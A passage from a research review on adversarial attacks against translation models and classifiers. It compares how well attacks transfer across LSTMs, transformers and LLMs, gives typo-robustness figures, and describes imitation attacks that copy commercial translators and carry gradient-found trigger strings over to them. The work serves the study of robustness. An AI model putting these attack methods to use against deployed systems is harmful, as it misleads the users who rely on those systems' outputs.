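The unreadable instructions worked almost as well as ordinary ones. But for the two smaller models, leaving out the instructions lowered the score by only two to four points, so most of the score didn't depend on them. The evidence is clearer for the 70-billion-parameter model, where the gap was nearly 12 points.

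The strings also keep some visible meaning, because the search starts from the original words in shuffled order and many of them survive. Duan and colleagues found that the models mostly relied on those words and ignored the noise around them. Shuffled words don't fully explain the result, since models that played no part in the search answered 80% of questions about an unreadable passage correctly, but only 54% when the passage was just shuffled and padded. However, the answers in the training set were correct, so the experiment shows that models can understand text despite noise but leaves open whether an attack's edits carry the meaning of a wrong output.

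Research on "subliminal learning" uses another kind of training data that looks wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a model told to be obsessed with cats generates sequences of numbers, and how a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. Text can evidently carry a signal that people would miss. But this research didn't involve attacks on inputs, and the paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of new weights.

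### A relabelling experiment for translation

Forcing a whole wrong translation is usually out of reach, so a version for translation would have to swap single words. Take three verbs and a fixed rule. Sentences with "helps" get "verhaftet" (arrests), sentences with "arrests" get "begrüßt" (greets), and sentences with "greets" get "hilft" (helps). For each sentence, a keyword attack edits the English until an ordinary model writes the assigned verb. The researchers then put that verb into the German reference and pair it with the edited English. (In practice, they would choose words that fit the same grammar.)

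The edits would have to leave the English verb unchanged and preserve the sentence's meaning. They also couldn't add a synonym of the assigned verb, or the new model would learn a correct translation. The dictionary check Wu and colleagues used would catch most synonyms, and human readers would need to check a sample of the edited sentences for changes in meaning.

A new model would then train on these pairs and on ordinary pairs that contain none of the three verbs in either language. The test is how the model translates ordinary sentences that contain "arrests".

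| Output for "arrests" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mostly "begrüßt" | The model learned the false rule, and the edits exploited a flaw of the first model |
| Often "verhaftet", but rarely when the training edits were random | The edits contain patterns that predict "verhaftet" in real text |
| Often "verhaftet", even when the training edits were random | The model learned the word elsewhere, perhaps from related forms such as "arrested" |

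A result in the second row would need a further test on text from another source. If the training text is news and the pattern fails in novels, the pattern is an artifact of how the text was collected, and therefore a dataset weakness. If it holds in both, it may be ordinary context, such as detectives often arresting people. Such context is useful for a model to learn, even though an attacker can exploit it.

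The image debate suggests two further controls. One would train a model on unedited sentences that the first model mistranslates, as Wallace did with images, to measure how much a model can learn from those mistakes alone. The other would train a model on sentences with edits that fool the first model but not freshly trained copies of it. If a model learned nothing from those edits but did learn from ordinary ones, there would be two kinds of text attack, as there are for images.

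The experiment looks feasible. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class, so matching it for three verbs would take 15,000 edited sentences. The attacks would take about 34 hours at the 8.2 seconds per sentence that Sadrizadeh and colleagues needed to force "guerre" into French translations, though the stricter rules on edits would make them slower. Finding enough sentences could be harder. If each verb occurs in one sentence in a thousand, the researchers would need about five million sentence pairs, and more if many of the attacks failed.

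## Do different architectures and larger models fail on the same inputs?

Different translation models often fail on similar altered sentences, possibly because they were trained on similar text, because their networks have the same flaw, or because no translator could handle those sentences. It is unclear whether transformers are harder to attack than LSTMs. Larger models handle typos much better, but they are usually trained on more data too.

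### LSTMs and transformers

Cheng and colleagues found a transformer harder to attack than their LSTM. With one keyword, *Seq2Sick*'s success rate was 17% lower, so about 83% instead of nearly 100%. The attack also had to change the input more, since BLEU between the original and altered texts was 0.13 lower.

Michel and colleagues compared the two designs under three attacks. The table shows the relative loss in chrF, averaged over translation from Czech, German and French into English. Some models take whole words as input, and others take subwords (pieces of words).

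| Permitted change | LSTM, words | Transformer, words | LSTM, subwords | Transformer, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 25.5% | 25.0% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Swapped letters | 24.2% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Near neighbours | 15.3% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 18.7% |

The transformer was slightly more robust to the first two attacks and less robust when the attack replaced words with near neighbours. The gap was largest for the word-based Czech models, at 20.7% against 15.0%. Michel and colleagues do not establish why.

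One possible reason is that the attack takes its replacements from neighbours in the target model's own embeddings, so the two designs faced different replacements. The Czech inputs altered for the transformer were also less similar to the originals, with a chrF of 0.75 compared with 0.78 for the other design. Michel and colleagues' success score accounts for this similarity, and by that score the attack still did better against the word-based transformers, by 0.03 to 0.04. For the subword models, the difference was less than 0.01 in all three languages, so most of the transformer's apparent weakness there came from larger changes to the input. A fairer test would give both designs the same altered sentences.

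Cheng and colleagues' comparison has a different problem, because they changed the tokenization along with the architecture. Their LSTM used words as tokens, and their transformer used subwords. A German keyword such as "verhaftet" may be several subword tokens, while the keyword loss raises the score of only one token at a time. A step size that suits one model's embeddings may also be too short to change any token in another model. Cheng and colleagues don't report retuning the attack, so the lower success rate may partly reflect a poor fit between the attack and the transformer.

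Transformers showed their clearest advantage in the hallucination experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, where a small transformer's translations collapsed far less often than an LSTM's. So the architecture that looks more robust depends on the kind of failure.

### What the tokeniser changes

Using subwords instead of words as input reduced the damage from swapped letters by about five percentage points for both architectures, while changing the architecture reduced it by at most two points. A subword model splits a misspelled word into pieces, so it keeps the letters that a word-based model loses. Some of the improvement may come from smaller edits, because the attack swapped letters in up to three subwords for subword models and up to three whole words for word-based models.

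A typo still disrupts a subword model, because the misspelled word is usually split into different tokens from the correct one. Peters and Martins counted the average number of tokens per English word before and after putting a keyboard typo in every word. The average rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for the older OPUS model, from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, and from 1.42 to 2.47 for Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model built from Llama 2. Tower's tokens were disrupted almost as much as those of OPUS, but its English-to-French translations lost an estimated 27 COMET points, compared with 73 for OPUS.

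The Korean results are further evidence that the tokeniser is not the main cause. Tower splits Korean words into more than six pieces on average, so a typo leaves more of the pieces intact. When every word had swapped letters, the overlap between the clean and misspelled token sequences was 50% for Tower and 28% for NLLB, another multilingual translation model. Yet when translating into English, Tower lost 26 points of quality and NLLB lost 23.

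### Sentences made for one translator and tested on another

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested the multilingual model mBART50 on English sentences that two attacks had altered to make the Marian translation models fail. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half. The last column gives the success rate when the attack used mBART50's own gradients.

| Attack and target language | Made for Marian, tested on Marian | Made for Marian, tested on mBART50 | Made for mBART50, tested on mBART50 |
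|---|---|---|---|
| *Seq2Sick*, French | 27.0% | 26.0% | 25.5% |
| *Seq2Sick*, German | 35.6% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| *Seq2Sick*, Chinese | 28.8% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, French | 36.5% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, German | 39.2% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, Chinese | 31.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% |

Adversarial sentences made for Marian worked about as well on mBART50 as sentences made using mBART50's own gradients. This was the most surprising result, because an attack that exploits the quirks of one network should work best on that network, as projected gradient attacks on images usually do.

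The attack had similar success rates on the two models, 27% and 26%, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report how many sentences fooled both. If the failures were independent, only about 7% of sentences would fool both, so the similar rates don't show that the models failed on the same sentences.

Ruined inputs would explain the pattern well. The nearest-neighbour attack turned the sentence about Oregon's drivers into "Theve eager is Oregon, C aren enlisting 5,000 drivers in theau's biggest experiment." No translation model could be expected to recover "The most eager" from that. A readable edit that changes the meaning can have the same effect, because the original reference translation is then wrong for every model. But the results would also fit a flaw common to transformers, the architecture of both models, or gaps shared by their training text.

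*TransFool* used gradients from Marian to attack mBART50 and reached success rates of 70% for French, 67% for German and 63% for Chinese, compared with 58% to 63% when it used mBART50's own gradients. However, the transfer attack also translated each new candidate with mBART50 and stopped only when one succeeded, using between 23 and 36 such queries per sentence on average. Even if each candidate had only a 4% chance of success, 27 independent tries would succeed 67% of the time. The result therefore shows that Marian's gradients are useful for finding sentences that fool mBART50, but it doesn't show that 70% of the sentences that fool one model also fool the other. The attack still used far fewer queries than the black-box attack of Zhang and colleagues, which needed 1,423 per sentence for a 56% success rate in French.

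Sadrizadeh and colleagues also used gradients from a model with a different target language. With gradients from English-to-German Marian, TransFool succeeded on 61% of sentences against English-to-French Marian and 62% against English-to-French mBART50. With gradients from English-to-French Marian, the rates against the English-to-German models were 66% and 64%. They conclude that the attack finds failures common to many translation models. However, changing "Oregon" to "Quebec" lowers BLEU against the original sentence's reference translation in any language. These tests also used 23 or 24 queries per sentence.

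### Classifiers trained on the same reviews

Attacks on classifiers transfer much less well, even between models trained on the same data. Kuleshov and colleagues trained four classifiers on the same Yelp reviews. Two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which process text in short sliding windows; one took words as input and the other took letters. The table shows accuracy on reviews altered to fool each classifier.

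| Reviews altered to fool | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word CNN | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Naive Bayes | **44.5%** | 80.8% | 79.9% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | 81.1% | **33.2%** | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| Word CNN | 78.2% | 82.5% | **34.5%** | 90.0% |
| Character CNN | 81.9% | 88.5% | 88.1% | **49.8%** |

The reviews altered to attack the LSTM cut its accuracy by more than 61 percentage points, but cut the accuracy of the other three classifiers by only four to nine. All four could have learned the same chance associations from the reviews, so if those associations fully explained the attack, the other three should have lost more accuracy. How each network uses the data evidently matters too.

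The data could still be part of the cause. The attack looks for the words that most affect its target and stops once it succeeds, so its reviews may not fool another classifier that learned the same associations but gave them slightly less weight. The reviews made for naive Bayes support this view. Naive Bayes uses only word counts, so an attack on it can exploit only patterns in those counts. Of all the reviews made for a different model, these did the most damage to the other three classifiers, lowering the scores of the LSTM and the word CNN by about 14 points each. However, some of these patterns may be real and not accidents of the dataset.

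The difference between classifiers and translators may also come from how researchers measure success. Replacing a word in a review with a near-synonym usually leaves the label correct, so a second classifier can still get it right. In translation, the same replacement can make the reference translation wrong, which lowers every translator's score.

### Copying a commercial translator

An attacker who can't see a commercial translator's gradients can train a copy of it. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a transformer on each service's German translations. All three copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on a standard test set. They estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

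They then attacked the copies with gradient-scored token swaps, trying to replace a German word in the output with its antonym without putting the antonym or a listed synonym into the input. The attack succeeded on 77% to 88% of 200 sentences. Of these successes, 22% also worked on Google's real system, 23% on Systran's and 12% on Bing's. These percentages count only attacks that had already succeeded on the copy, so they are true transfer rates, unlike the figures for Marian and mBART50.

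In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's translator output "22°C", which is about 72°F. The edit changes the meaning by only two degrees, so the translation is wrong.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked an ordinary transformer trained on human translations of the same English sentences. Its adversarial examples worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made for the copy. The two models had the same design and read the same English text, so the difference must have come from the German translations. A network can evidently pick up another system's weaknesses by learning from its output. This doesn't show whether those weaknesses originally came from the data or the design of Google's system.

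In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained two German-to-English transformers of the same design on separate halves of a collection of talks. They used an attack that turns the input into nonsense while keeping the translation the same. Of the successful attacks on one model, 11.5% also worked on the other, compared with 38% between a copy and its original. Chance associations would mostly differ between the two halves, so the attacks that worked on both models probably did so because of the shared design or patterns common to all the talks.

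Imitation makes models unusually alike, so the remaining gap doesn't measure the effect of shared data. BLEU between the outputs of a copy and its original was 69.7, compared with 62.1 for two transformers trained separately on the same data. Wallace and colleagues don't report a test of transfer between those two transformers, which would have been a better comparison.

They also tested a defence in which the original model sometimes gives a different translation, chosen to disrupt the training of a copy. This lowered the transfer rate from 38% to as little as 27%, but also reduced translation quality somewhat.

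Attacks that add text provide the clearest evidence of shared failures, because they leave the original sentence intact. Adding "Siehe" (German for "see") seven times to the end of English sentences changed Systran's translations so much that they scored only 5.5 BLEU against its original translations, with no penalty for extra words. Two strings of seven random tokens left the score at about 60, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the failure. In 76 of 100 tests, another string made Bing leave out both the string and whatever followed it. Wallace and colleagues found the "Siehe" string and the Bing string using only the copies' gradients.

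### Language models and typos

Large language models cope much better with misspelled text than older translators do. Peters and Martins estimated how many COMET points English-to-French translations would lose if every word had a typo:

| Model | Parameters | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.23 billion | 71 | 64 | 47 | 73 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 22 | 22 | 4 | 25 |
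| Tower | 7 billion | 19 | 19 | 3 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not public | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The ranking was the same on real social media posts, where human editors had corrected about 7% of the English words. In translation into German, OPUS lost 6.5 points of estimated quality on the uncorrected posts, while GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2.

A spelling corrector can make up for much of the weakness of OPUS, the older model. When at least half of the words had typos, correcting them first raised OPUS's scores by more than 40 points in some tests, while GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. On social media text from Reddit, the corrector lowered average scores for all four models.

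*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate lowered performance by 9.9% in small Gemma models and 3.7% in large ones, averaged over several tasks and languages. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores but didn't seem to make them more robust to typos.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tests models with up to 13 billion parameters on real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. All of them did worse on the misspelled text. The most robust were the mT5 models, which have an encoder and a decoder like the translators discussed here. The paper suggests that this is probably because of their huge training set. Models with only a decoder, such as BLOOM and Falcon, were more vulnerable, especially when finding names in a text.

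There is less recent evidence about summarisation. *AdvSumm* (2025) describes how changing a person's name can make a summary biased and unfaithful to the text. It proposes adversarial training with projected gradient attacks on the encoder's output, where the changes don't have to correspond to real words. But a model that resists these attacks may still fail on some real edits, just as a classifier did after Ebrahimi and colleagues trained it on shifted embeddings.

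### Searching for hard sentences

Random typos are an easier test than a deliberate search. Kalikman and colleagues ran a gradient search without access to the translators. The same resulting texts lowered average quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, a 27-billion-parameter translation model. The two language models were therefore only slightly more robust than NLLB.

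The altered texts themselves may cause much of the trouble. On a five-point scale, people rated the grammar of the original texts at 4.0 and that of the altered ones at 2.4, while plausibility fell from 4.4 to 2.8. Ratings of NLLB's translations fell much less, from 3.8 to 3.4, and the margins of error overlapped. One altered text says that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes, which NLLB translated into German as not being helpful to them. Kalikman and colleagues count this as an error, but a human translator might have made the same guess. In another case, NLLB left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before the change, which is more clearly an error. People didn't rate the translations by Gemini or TranslateGemma, so the evidence for those models comes only from automatic scores.

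Zogaj and colleagues trained several versions of their rewriting model, including one that learned only from the scores of NLLB's Italian translations and another that learned only from those of a Helsinki-NLP model. On the original texts, NLLB scored 0.63 and the Helsinki model 0.62. The rewriter trained against NLLB lowered these scores to 0.54 and 0.50, and the one trained against the Helsinki model to 0.55 and 0.50. As with Marian and mBART50, targeting a particular model gave almost no advantage.

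The rewriters seem to have learned what makes English hard to translate in general. The best one was trained against both models, and "low key", "real deal" and "dead set" were among the most common word pairs in its texts. One rewrite describes a celebrity's new image as "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". Such idioms are known to be hard for translators, and the difficulty is not specific to one network.

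Human ratings suggest that the translations did get worse. Ten native German speakers rated NLLB's German translations of the original texts at 56.5 out of 100 and those of the rewritten texts at 41.3, although the rewriter had trained only on scores for Italian. Their ratings of the English fell much less, by 7 points for naturalness and 3 for grammar. Among the rewritten texts, how natural the English seemed was not significantly linked to how well NLLB translated it. The ratings are strong evidence that the difficulty carries over to another language, but they don't test transfer to a new model, because NLLB was also used to train the rewriter.

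### Size or training data?

None of these studies separates the effect of a model's size from that of its training data. Peters and Martins come closest by comparing NLLB and M2M100 models of nearly the same size, which differed greatly in robustness. Even an NLLB model with 600 million parameters, half the size of M2M100, was more robust than M2M100. But the two families differ in training methods and languages as well as data, and the smallest NLLB model was distilled from one with 54 billion parameters.

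Tower is twice the size of the main NLLB model but not consistently more robust. When every word had swapped letters, it lost slightly less quality than NLLB in translation from English into French, but more from French into English (28 points against 21). In the Gemma family, by contrast, larger models lost less. But developers may train the larger versions on more text, so even a comparison within one family doesn't isolate the effect of size. For GPT-3.5, neither the size nor the training data is public.

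A cleaner experiment would train a small and a large network of the same design on each of two datasets, one narrow and one broad, using the same tokeniser throughout. If broad data matters more than size, the small network trained on the broad set should be more robust than the large network trained on the narrow one. Researchers would need to attack each of the four models separately, then test every successful adversarial sentence on the other three. This would show which models are harder to fool and whether they fail on the same sentences.
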